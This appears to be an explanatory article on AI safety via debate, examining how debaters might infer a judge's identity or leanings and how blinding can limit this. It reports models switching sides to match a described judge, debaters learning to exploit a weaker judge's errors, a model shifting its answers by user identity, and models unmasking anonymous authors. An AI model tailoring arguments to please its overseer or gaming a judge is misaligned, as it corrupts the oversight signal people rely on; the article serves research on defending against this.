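# Hiding the judge's identity from AI debaters, and what they can still infer

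## Why it matters whether a debater knows its judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be a person or an AI model, usually one weaker than the debaters. Debate is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisors.

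Debate works only if the better case tends to win. A debater that knows who is judging can also win by arguing to that judge's views or defending whichever side the judge already favors. Changing an argument or a side in this way is called tailoring. Designers can try to prevent it by blinding, which is any measure intended to keep a debater from learning who the judge is or what the judge is like. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that blinds AI debaters and then measures what they can still infer about the judge. Much of the evidence on blinding therefore comes from peer review, online forums, courts and chatbot conversations, where people hide an identity or others try to guess one. The debate experiments bear on whether debaters would use knowledge of the judge if they had it.

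### The debate protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads everything and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to maximize its probability of winning. Because the judge's verdict is the training reward, the debaters learn to do more of whatever persuades the judge.

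Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska, the other Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it is warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge, who had never thought about passports, ends up deciding on a point small enough to check. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a judge far weaker than the debaters can still reward the honest one, because each debater has a strong incentive to expose the other's lies.

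They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP. If the same judge watches two perfect players debate, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that theorists believe is much larger. The judge in this analogy is a fixed algorithm that returns true or false and has no preferences for a debater to appeal to. They say that whether debate works with human judges is an empirical question.

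In the vacation example, whether a passport arrives in time is a fact, but whether warm weather beats snow depends on the traveler. If the judge is the traveler, a debater that learns she loves snow and argues for Alaska is giving good advice. Tailoring does harm when the judge's own tastes should not settle the question. In one dilemma that researchers have put to language models, a scientist realizes that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. On a factual question, the opponent can produce a source or expose a contradiction, which limits how much a judge's leaning can help a weak case. No source can settle the scientist's dilemma, and two careful judges can accept all the same facts and still rule differently because one gives more weight to duty and the other to consequences. Knowing the judge's outlook therefore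 helps a debater most on questions of value.

AI judges have leanings too, just as people do. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that, on questions where people disagree, language models were fairly neutral when they answered directly but much more likely to take a stance when they acted as judges or debaters. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked models to rate a set of 27,756 persuasive arguments with controlled stances. The models rated a bare assertion that agreed with their trained beliefs above a well-made counter-argument, even when told to judge rhetoric alone. An AI judge's leanings are arguably easier to learn than a person's, because anyone with access to the same model can question it in advance.

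In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, because human time is expensive. Such a model takes on the leanings of the people who supplied the verdicts. Hiding those people's names from the debaters would not hide their leanings, which would still affect every reward the debaters received.

### Name, type and ruling tendency

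A debater can know its judge in three ways, which matter to different degrees. It might learn the judge's name. It might learn the judge's type, meaning any trait that changes how the judge rules, such as political leaning, moral outlook or expertise. Or it might learn the judge's ruling tendency, meaning how the judge is likely to rule on the question being debated.

To tailor its arguments, a debater needs to know only the judge's type or ruling tendency. A name is useful only if it leads to other information, such as a public record, a profile, or a file of earlier verdicts. A permanent code number can link a judge to earlier verdicts just as well as a name can. A debater can also learn a judge's ruling tendency without learning the judge's type. For example, if a judge interrupts to say that one side's main argument looks weak, the debater knows which way the verdict is heading without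 knowing the judge's politics.

Removing the judge's name is a weak form of blinding. It stops a debater from looking the judge up, but it doesn't hide anything the judge writes or does during the debate. Anything a debater observes that depends on who the judge is can serve as an inference channel. Residual inference is what the debater can still work out after blinding.

### What debaters do with a description of the judge

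The most direct evidence that debaters would use such information comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 300 subjective questions, chosen because they have no correct answer: 50 moral dilemmas from one dataset, 200 scenarios from another, and 50 contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

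Before any debate, the researchers asked each of four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) every question five times and took the most common answer as the model's view. They then reworded the questions and dropped every scenario on which any model changed its answer. That left 145 scenarios on which all four models' views were stable by this test, which the researchers describe as relatively weak.

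For each scenario, the researchers hand-wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In one example, the model had put duty above retribution, so they described a vindictive judge inclined toward vigilante justice. They gave the model the question, the two possible stances and the description of the judge, told it that its goal was to convince the judge and win, and asked it to choose which stance to defend. In a comparison condition, the model made the same choice with the same goal but without the description.

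The models rarely moved away from the view they had expressed earlier when they had no description of the judge, but all four did so substantially more often when they were given one. The researchers had written each judge to hold the opposite view, so the models were moving toward the judge's view. The increase was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) both in debates and in consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues one side with no opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates. Having an opponent, which debate relies on to keep the parties honest, therefore did not reliably reduce switching.

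The model was instructed to win in both conditions and only the description of the judge changed, so the instruction alone can't explain the difference in results. However, every description clashed with the model's view. Without a condition in which the judge's outlook was irrelevant to the question, the experiment does not show how much of the switching came from the judge's views and how much from having any character sketch in the prompt. The judge's views are the much more likely explanation, because the effect was large and consistent.

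A bigger limit is that the judge described to the debaters did not exist. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave the verdicts, never received the description and was told to stay analytical and objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters changed the side they chose, but it cannot show that the change won them more debates. The paper lists how the choice of side affects win rates as an open question.

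A debater that abandons its own view to please the judge may even become less persuasive. All four models were more persuasive, as measured by Elo ratings (the scoring system used in chess), when they argued for positions they had held beforehand. However, when a different AI model compared single arguments side by side, it rated those written against a debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The ratings also come from debates in which both sides had written for a fictional audience, so they are a poor guide to what well-aimed tailoring would achieve. If the judge really held the described views, the gain from arguing the judge's side might easily outweigh the loss.

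Debate training puts a model in roughly the same position as one that is told to win and told what the judge likes, so the result matters even if it may be unsurprising that such a model picks what the judge likes. Training rewards the debater for winning, and any information about the judge that reaches it will serve the same purpose as the character sketch. Carro and colleagues used ordinary prompts and no debate training, and their models still adapted to the judge.

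### How the judge's beliefs change what debate achieves

Whether tailoring arguments to the judge helps a debater depends on how much the judge's prior beliefs affect the verdict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with firm views on COVID-19 as judges. Half agreed with the scientific consensus ("mainstream") and half were skeptical of it. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease before and after one of two procedures. In the first, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim over three rounds and the judge could question either. In the second, a single GPT-4o consultant argued for one side, which was correct half the time.

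| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | about 10 points |

The figures of 15.2 and 4.7 points are the gaps between final accuracy under debate and under consultancy, not the improvement that debate brought to each group. The smaller gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges somewhat more accurate. The contrast was largest among judges who began with the right answer and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one. Of these, 39.5% of the mainstream judges were still right afterward, compared with 60.9%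 of the skeptics. The conference version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports that debate's overall lead over consultancy was 4 to 10 points.

This evidence gives some support for blinding, because it shows that the same adviser can affect different types of judge quite differently, so a persuader would have reason to want to know the type. It also suggests that blinding may matter less in debate, because having an opponent reduces these differences. Mainstream and skeptical judges ended up about equally accurate after debate, and the debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence with both groups. But no one had described the human judges to these debaters, so they knew little about whom they were addressing. The result may not hold for debaters that know more.

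The same researchers also ran something close to a test of blinding. They gave AI judges personas that copied the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants, and ran debates in which the debaters either knew the persona or did not. The judges reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew and 77.3% when they did not. This gap is too small to support fitting debates to the judge, though Rahman and colleagues take it as a point in favor. In the main text they test each figure against the human judges' 70.1%, not against each other, and if each rests on about as many debates as the human study's 448, chance alone would often produce a difference of 1.2 points. Accuracy is also a poor measure of tailoring. Both debaters knew the persona, and if both played to it, their efforts could cancel out, leaving accuracy unchanged even though the arguments had less to do with the merits.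 The result is evidence against a large loss of accuracy on factual questions when two evenly matched debaters learn the judge's type. It has no bearing on questions without a right answer, or on a debater that may choose its side.

A later experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), gives a sense of how much a judge's type can matter. It used claims about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, and debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers recorded the judges' prior beliefs but did not share them with the debaters. In this part of the study, they also generated the debates in advance, so the debaters could observe nothing that depended on the judge. This blinded the debaters very thoroughly, but it also meant that the judges could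 not ask questions.

The AI judges in that study behaved differently. When the researchers wrote a true general belief about the topic into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions, it picked the correct claim 93% of the time after debate. When they wrote in a false one, it picked the correct claim 8% of the time, down from 13% before the debate. Anyone who knew which belief the judge held could have predicted its verdict more than 90% of the time without reading the arguments. This is close to the worst case, since the planted belief bore directly on the claim under debate. Other models were more open to correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the false beliefs, went from 4% correct before debate to 20% after. Even so, a debater free to choose its side before a judge like Sonnet 4 would gain far more from knowing the judge's beliefs than from making a better argument.

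### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

A debater that cannot choose its side can still tailor its arguments to the judge, but the evidence on whether tailoring makes them more persuasive is mixed. Most of it comes from experiments in which a chatbot with no opponent tries to change a person's mind.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) review conflicting findings on whether personalization makes AI more persuasive. In one large political study, GPT-4 with personal information about its audience persuaded people more successfully than human opponents did. Personalization also looked like the most effective strategy in a post hoc analysis of three political experiments by Lin and colleagues. But when they ran a fourth experiment with a control group that received no personalized answers, they found no significant difference. A study with 77,000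 participants also found personalization ineffective. The positive results come from weaker comparisons. GPT-4's advantage over human opponents does not show that the personal information was the cause, and Lin and colleagues' first three experiments lacked the control group they added in the fourth.

Yazan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 407 participants. Each read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier, saw what experts recommended, and talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. All the assistants drew on the same prepared arguments, but some explained them through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some adopted a warm tone. The assistant with a neutral tone and no personal references persuaded people most. Personal framing and warmth each made the assistant less persuasive, but an assistant that used both was about as persuasive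 as the neutral one.

Pooling studies has not yet settled whether personal information makes an AI more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and human persuaders about equally effective on average, with wide variation across settings. Only one of its twelve estimates came from a condition in which the AI had personal information, which is far too little to isolate the effect of that information.

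On balance, adding someone's demographics or hobbies to a message seems to help little, and it sometimes does harm. Knowing the judge could still help a debater more than this suggests. The flood-barrier assistant knew a participant's hobbies but not their decision, whereas the judge descriptions in the stance-choice experiment came close to stating how the judge would rule. Psychologists Teeny and Matz, as summarized by Yazan and colleagues, argue that tailoring should work only on traits that people give weight to in their own thinking, and they suggest personality or moral foundations as better targets than age or occupation. On a moral question, a judge's type is made up of traits of this kind.

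The chatbots in these studies were only prompted, but debate training would reward debaters over thousands of rounds for whatever sways a particular kind of listener. In their survey of earlier work, Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors, a failure researchers call judge hacking. If this can happen in mathematics, where answers can be checked, moral questions are unlikely to be safer.

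### Working out a type from a cue

Hiding the judge's description may not solve the problem, because a debater can still guess the judge's type. Simple arithmetic shows how accurate that guess can be.

Suppose each debate draws its judge from a pool of 100. On moral questions, 30 of these judges put rules first and 70 put outcomes first. Before a debater learns anything about its judge, its best estimate of the chance that the judge is rule-minded is 30%, the base rate. The judge then asks whether anyone in the scenario had made a promise. If 60% of rule-minded judges and 20% of the others would ask such a question, a rule-minded judge is three times as likely to ask it, so the question has a likelihood ratio of 3.

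| | Asks about promises | Does not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-minded judges | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Outcome-minded judges | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Of the 32 judges who would ask, 18 are rule-minded, so the debater's estimate rises from 30% to 56%. The same calculation in odds is quicker and works for any cue:

odds after the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio = (30/70) × 3 = 90/70

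Odds of 90 to 70 mean 90 chances in 160, which is again 56%. The cue nearly doubles the estimate but leaves it only a little above 50%. A debater that hears no question about promises should lower its estimate to 18%, because 12 of the 68 judges who do not ask about promises are rule-minded.

A second cue with a likelihood ratio of 3 would triple the odds again, to 270 to 70, or 79%, but only if the cues are independent within each type. A question about promises followed by one about contracts probably reflects a single habit of mind, and treating them as separate evidence would make the debater overconfident.

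Blinding is meant to push each cue's likelihood ratio toward 1. A cue with a ratio of exactly 1 is equally common among both types of judge, so the debater learns nothing from it. The debater then has to guess from the base rate, and that guess is sometimes good.

A debater wants to win the verdict, so it has to turn what it infers about the judge's type into a prediction of how the judge will rule. Suppose rule-minded judges favor side A on this question 80% of the time and outcome-minded judges 30% of the time, whatever the quality of the arguments. A debater that knows only the make-up of the pool should choose side B, which wins 55% of the time. If the judge asks about promises, the debater should switch to side A, which then has a 58% chance of winning. A debater that switches only in that case wins about 60% of the time, and one that knew every judge's type for certain would win 73%.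 Blinding that removed the cue entirely would lower the debater's win rate from 60% to 55%. Hiding only the individual judge could not lower it further, because the debater would still know the make-up of the pool.

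## Withholding metadata and standardizing the judge's interface

A language model works from the text that its software sends it. In a debate, this text includes the question, the speeches and whatever the judge writes, but the software may also add an account name, the time of day or notes from earlier conversations. Most of this metadata doesn't help a debater argue its case, so withholding it is the easiest way to hide the judge's identity. Standardizing the interface goes further by also limiting what judges can send and when.

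### What reaches a debater besides the judge's words

| Field | What it can reveal | How to remove it | What removal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, email or account ID | Employer, public record, earlier verdicts | Store it separately and give the judge a new code for each debate | Staff must match codes to people for pay and audits |
| Profile or persona text | Politics, occupation, expertise | Send none | Debaters may misread a question that depends on the judge's situation |
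| Language and locale | Country, first language | Run every debate in one language with one setting | Some judges must work in a second language |
| Timestamps | Time zone, working hours | Replace them with round numbers | Debaters may need a date for questions about current events |
| Reply delay | How sure the judge is | Release messages on a fixed schedule | Slower debates |
| Judge assignment | Expertise, panel, shift | Assign judges at random and hide the queue | No matching of experts to questions |
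| Stored memory | Anything the judge has told the system before | Start each debate in a fresh session | Debaters lose useful background, such as agreed definitions |
| Files and settings | Username, folder names, preferences | Run the debater in an empty workspace under a shared account | Staff must supply documents by hand |

Most of these drawbacks are administrative, but withholding profile text can also leave a question without a single answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) points out that when a real user asks an ambiguous question, the right reading depends on that person's situation, goals and values. Without a profile, the debaters would have to guess or ask, as they would for the traveler choosing between Alaska and Bali. A designer can reduce this problem by writing the relevant facts into the question (she has no passport yet, she loves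 snow) and withholding the rest.

### The email address in Claude Code

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested whether AI models can name a writer from the text alone (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026). In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written. Because the address was in the prompt, a correct answer was no evidence that the model had recognized the writing. The researchers switched to the API, which lets programs call a model directly, and kept Claude Code only for a few runs in which knowing the account holder was unlikely to matter.

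*User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) found that Claude Code put the user's email address into the model's context whenever the user had logged in with an Anthropic account. A name could also reach the model through the working folder, memory files, or the settings of Git, a program that records changes to code.

To see whether this mattered, Zhong and colleagues compiled a list of 280 users in four equal groups: prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. For each user, Claude completed the same 100 or so items per task. The tasks included predicting what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard problem, and grading an answer, none of which should depend on who is asking. When the user was a prominent AI figure, Claude's confidence that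 it would act as it had just said fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and it graded slightly more harshly. For the researcher who leads Claude's character training, confidence fell by 5 points. The invented people produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer alone made some difference.

The pattern held when an email address was the only clue. In a repeat with another model, GLM-5.2, the address alone lowered confidence by 0.65 to 0.81 points, roughly half the effect of a fuller description.

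These shifts are small, and Zhong and colleagues did not study debate. Debate training would reward a model for pleasing the judge, whereas their tasks did not reward it for pleasing the user, so a debater might exploit the same information much more. But few judges are famous enough for a model to recognize, and an unknown judge's address is useful mainly for the employer or country it suggests. The account may also belong to the researcher who runs the debaters, in which case the address is a clue to the judge only if, for example, the laboratory uses its own staff as judges.

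Withholding the judge's identity from a debater is more reliable than telling the debater to ignore it. When Zhong and colleagues told Claude to grade objectively, the gap between prominent and ordinary users narrowed but did not close. Reading Claude's reasoning would not have exposed the effect of identity either, since it explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials.

### Memory and profiles

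Chat applications can send much more than an address. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT saves details to memory either when a user asks it to or automatically. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on past chats. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes how the application keeps a detailed summary of earlier conversations and inserts it at the start of each new one. This spoiled an experiment in which he asked the model to work out where a photograph was taken. He had to start again after realizing that the model could identify his home town from his earlier chats.

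Willison asked ChatGPT to reproduce the summary. The result is the model's own account of what it had received, so it is good evidence of the contents but not proof. The copy he posted (2025) includes the name on his account, his country, the local hour, his device and his average message length. It also includes his occupation, his interest in voting systems, his habit of cross-checking facts and his dislike of wordy answers. A debater with a similar summary of its judge would know what kind of argument the judge rewards before the judge wrote anything.

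Users can switch this memory off, and since August 2025 they have been able to confine it to a single project. If all the debates are in the same project, however, memory can still carry information about the judge from one to the next. Profile text, such as the custom instructions a user writes for the model, also needs to be blocked. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared custom instructions with memory as two ways of giving ChatGPT a user's political orientation, so blocking only one leaves the other open. Keeping data on the judge's own computer doesn't solve the problem either. The chat program in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) stores conversations in the browser, but its built-in assistant sends titles, summaries, memories and preferences to whichever model the user has chosen.

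Calling the model through the API avoids most of this. However, in August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 had access to the current date even through the API, apparently from a hidden prompt that his own instructions did not override. The date reveals almost nothing about a judge, but a vendor could add other information in the same way. Designers who need to be certain what a debater receives would have to run a model on their own machines.

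### Timing and assignment

One timestamp shows little more than the hour a judge was working, but many together can show the judge's time zone. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (2026) inferred the time zones of online communities from hourly activity counts alone. It used whole communities because pooled activity gives a much stronger signal than one person's. A few messages from one judge are therefore weak evidence, but a judge who keeps the same code through hundreds of debates builds up a record similar to a community's.

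Reply delay is more useful for predicting how a judge will rule than for identifying the judge. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that people tend to choose faster between two options when their preference is strong. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds, and builds faster when the preference is stronger. In this model, with the two choices scored +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the strength of the preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model to show that an AI model cannot always adapt to an unfamiliar type of person from choices alone, but can from choices and response times together.

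The time a judge takes to reply in a debate is a much noisier signal than the time taken to choose between two buttons, because it includes reading, typing and interruptions. It would be most informative if the judge had to pick a favorite after every round. A language model cannot detect the delay unless its software passes on the times, so it is easy to withhold this information.

Even if the judge's messages reveal nothing, a debater that learns its case went to the bioethics panel knows something about the judge's expertise. Records of who judges which case can also leak. In November 2025 ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, learned of a flaw in OpenReview, the software that runs its peer review. Attackers had used it to collect the hidden names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed immediately, according to ICLR's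 later retrospective. The reviewing pages had hidden these names, but the underlying system still stored them. A debater with access to tools or the web could find a similar list of judges, so that list belongs on a system that debaters cannot reach.

### Signals the judge does not know about

A judge can't withhold signals she doesn't know she is sending, which often include stored memories and reply delays. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more extreme case. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the four, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size during each reply, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The participants wore the same headset throughout and learned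 about the sensing only after the second conversation.

Before participants knew, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across the study, they moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

The main experiment cannot show that the body data made the difference, because the chatbot was told to adapt only when it also had the data. In a smaller preliminary test that separated the two, four researchers looked for signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotion. They found them in 99.6% of judgments when it had both the data and the instruction, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the data. The data alone rarely led to visible adaptation, but debate training could teach a debater to use such data without being told to.

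This evidence applies most directly to judges who use headsets, cameras or microphones, because typed debates don't transmit heart rates. Warning the judge may not be enough, since one participant who knew about the sensing said they still couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with it. Wei and colleagues recommend logging which signals the model received, when it received them, and which instructions were active. A similar log would let debate designers check for all the fields in the table above.

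### From open conversation to fixed slots

Stripping metadata leaves everything the judge sends on purpose, which was a lot in the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues. Two human debaters argued over a question about a science-fiction story that the judge had not read, and they saw everything the judge submitted. Before the debate, the judge wrote down any first thoughts and a probability for each answer. After each round, the judge could write up to 750 characters of questions or comments, then updated the probabilities and decided whether to continue.

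Michael and colleagues hid participants' identities from one another until they had filled in a feedback form after the debate. They also showed the judge both debaters' speeches at the same time, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write. But the 19 participants all worked at New York University, and the experiment ran for months, so a debater who saw the names after each debate could have learned to recognize a judge's habits.

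The debaters could learn more from the judge's running probabilities than from a profile. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. If the judge reported 70% for answer A, both debaters knew, without guessing the judge's type, that debater A would score −0.51 and debater B −1.74 if the debate ended there. The first report revealed little in these debates, because the story was unfamiliar and 91% of judges' starting estimates were between 45% and 55%. On a moral question, the first report would often show which way the judge leaned before either debater had argued.

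In 29% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge already held. That is only about seven debates, and the debaters may have guessed the intuition rather than learned it from the judge's comments.

Designers can close these channels one at a time:

| Restriction | What it hides from the debater | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private probabilities | The judge's current leaning | Debaters can't see which points are still in doubt |
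| Fixed question slots and a fixed number of rounds | When the judge interrupts, and whether the judge wants to hear more | The judge can't follow up at once or stop early |
| Equal numbers of questions per side | Which side the judge presses harder | Some questions are filler |
| Delayed, batched delivery | Reply delay and working hours | Judges wait, or handle several debates at once |
| One spelling and formatting convention | Regional spelling, punctuation habits | Very little |
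| Menus in place of free text | The judge's wording | The judge can't ask a question that nobody foresaw |

The COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues used part of this design. The number of rounds was fixed, so judges could not signal anything by continuing a debate, but they still wrote their questions as free text.

Desai and colleagues report a case in which British spelling helped a model name the reviewer of a scientific paper. Formatting can also identify AI judges. In the same study, models associated curly quotation marks with GPT and spaces around dashes with Claude. A simple program can standardize both, but it leaves the judge's word choice unchanged, and word choice alone can identify a writer.

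Limiting the judge to a menu of questions does the most harm, because free questions can expose a weak case. When Michael and colleagues had judges question a single adviser, 52% of the wrong verdicts involved a judge who failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate the opponent can bring out that evidence, so limiting the judge's questions should do less harm. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues supports this, since debate raised human judges' accuracy even though they couldn't ask anything. Running the same debates with free and restricted questions would measure the harm directly, but nobody seems to have done so.

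### One message, step by step

In an example debate, the question is whether a scientist should keep working if the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction. Debater A argues that she should keep working, and debater B argues that she should stop. The judge, a retired army chaplain, writes to B: "I'm 65% for A. Didn't she promise her colleagues she'd finish the programme?? Surely that counts for something." This is his second question to B, and he has not yet asked A anything.

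The software attaches his email address at a chaplaincy, a profile giving his occupation, a British English setting, the name of his panel, a stored note that he often asks about oaths, and the folder name "sermons". It also records that he wrote at 6:14 a.m., 38 seconds after B's speech arrived.

| Step | What the debater still receives | What it can still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw message | Everything above | His name, career and likely moral outlook, and his current leaning |
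| Withhold the account, profile, locale, panel, memory and files | The full message, its time and delay, and the question count | His leaning, his nationality (from "programme"), his interest in promises |
| Keep probabilities private | The same without "I'm 65% for A" | That he is pressing B harder, and from "Surely" that he sympathizes with A |
| Allow one question per side in each round | One question to each debater, with its time and delay | His sympathy, from the tone but no longer from the count |
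| Deliver questions in batches at fixed times | One question to each debater | His tone, spelling and interest in promises |
| Standardize spelling and punctuation | "Didn't she promise her colleagues she'd finish the program? Surely that counts for something." | His tone and his interest in promises |
| Replace free text with a menu | "What does the scientist owe to other people?" | An interest in obligations |

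The first step removes the most evidence about the judge and barely harms the debate. After the last step, only the judge's choice of topic remains, which is still evidence. In the earlier example, 30% of the pool put rules first, and a question about promises raised the debater's estimate that it faced such a judge to 56%. If 60% of rule-minded judges and 40% of the others would choose the broader menu item, the likelihood ratio for that choice is 1.5. The odds become 45 to 70, so the estimate rises from 30% to 39%.

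The broader item also makes the question worse, because Debater B can answer it by talking about the scientist's duty to the people the weapon would kill, without mentioning the promise. A menu item about promises would get the judge a better answer, but if judges chose it at the same rates as they would ask the question in their own words, the debater's estimate would go back up to 56%.

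## What the wording of a judge's questions gives away

Withholding metadata leaves a judge's wording unchanged, including the retired chaplain's "programme" and "Surely". Such wording can help a debater work out exactly who the judge is, but working out only what kind of person the judge is takes much less evidence.

### From wording to a person or a type

Language models learn by predicting text, and they predict it better when they can infer who is probably writing. For example, someone who writes "colour" will probably also write "organise". Training therefore teaches a model how different groups of people write, and it can also teach the model how a particular person writes if that person has published enough.

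| Feature | Example in a judge's question | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "Did she honour the agreement?" | Where the judge went to school |
| Punctuation | A space before every question mark | A French speaker, or a personal habit |
| Syntax | "Since when she knows this?" | First language |
| Stock phrases | "What's the counterfactual?" | Training in economics or philosophy |
| Loaded vocabulary | "Illegal immigrants" where others write "undocumented migrants" | Political leaning |
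| Self-description | "As a nurse, I'd want to know who was told." | Occupation, and perhaps outlook |

A debater can infer a judge's type more easily than the judge's name because many judges share a type. In the earlier pool of 100 judges, 30 put rules first. If the judge uses a phrase that rule-minded judges are four times as likely as others to use, the debater's estimate that the judge is rule-minded rises from 30% to 63%. A debater trying to identify one particular judge out of the 100 starts from 1%, and a cue of the same strength raises that only to 4%. Four independent cues would raise it to 72%. If the judge could be any of 3,300 people, four cues would raise the estimate to only 7%, and the debater would need six to pass 50%. Real cues often overlap, so the debater would usually need more of them.

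Cues can combine, as they did when British spelling helped a model name a reviewer. The reviewer, writing for *Nature Sustainability*, described themselves as "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and made a specialist point about whether economic growth makes countries happier in the long run. According to Claude Fable 5.2's explanation, the specialist point left only a few candidates, and the British spelling and slightly non-native syntax ruled out most of those. The model named the reviewer correctly, with a stated confidence of 27%.

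A model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced the answer. Still, when Desai and colleagues sorted Fable 5.2's explanations for 5,000 reviews by topic, the model was right more often when it cited technical reasoning or references to earlier research, and less often when it discussed the review's format. Content seems to matter as well as style, although knowing the topic alone was a poor substitute for reading the full text.

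### Naming the writer of an unsigned review

Desai and colleagues gave each model a single text and asked it to list its observations, name the author and state its confidence. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

Their largest test used 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Peer reviews are fairly close to a judge's feedback, because a reviewer also reads someone else's case, looks for weaknesses and recommends a verdict. The conference never published these reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorized the answers. One of the researchers, who had co-chaired the conference's program, ran this test himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

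| Model | Share of reviews whose author it named |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

The scoring allowed for shortened first names and missing middle names. Under exact matching, Fable 5.2's score falls to 50.2%, which is still remarkable for a task with no list to choose from. The ability is also improving quickly. Opus 5.5 identified 17% of usernames from Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months later, identified 31%.

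These averages understate how useful the guesses could be to a debater, because the best model's stated confidence is a good guide to whether its guess is right. On a mix of published reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were correct. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers. A debater could tailor its case to the judge when it was fairly sure who the judge was, and argue normally the rest of the time.

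Safety training offers little protection here. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on fewer than 2% of texts when the researchers called them through the API. Even a model that always refused to name people could still act on a guess without stating it.

### Familiarity, length and candidate lists

ICML reviewers are unusually easy to identify because most of them publish research. To measure how much this matters, Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate how familiar it was with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews written by people it rated 0, and for 76% of those written by people it rated 3.

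Other kinds of text show the same pattern. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 2% of Reddit comments when the account had no other recorded activity in that forum over a year, and 69% when the account had more than 500 posts and comments there. It also identified who wrote 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings.

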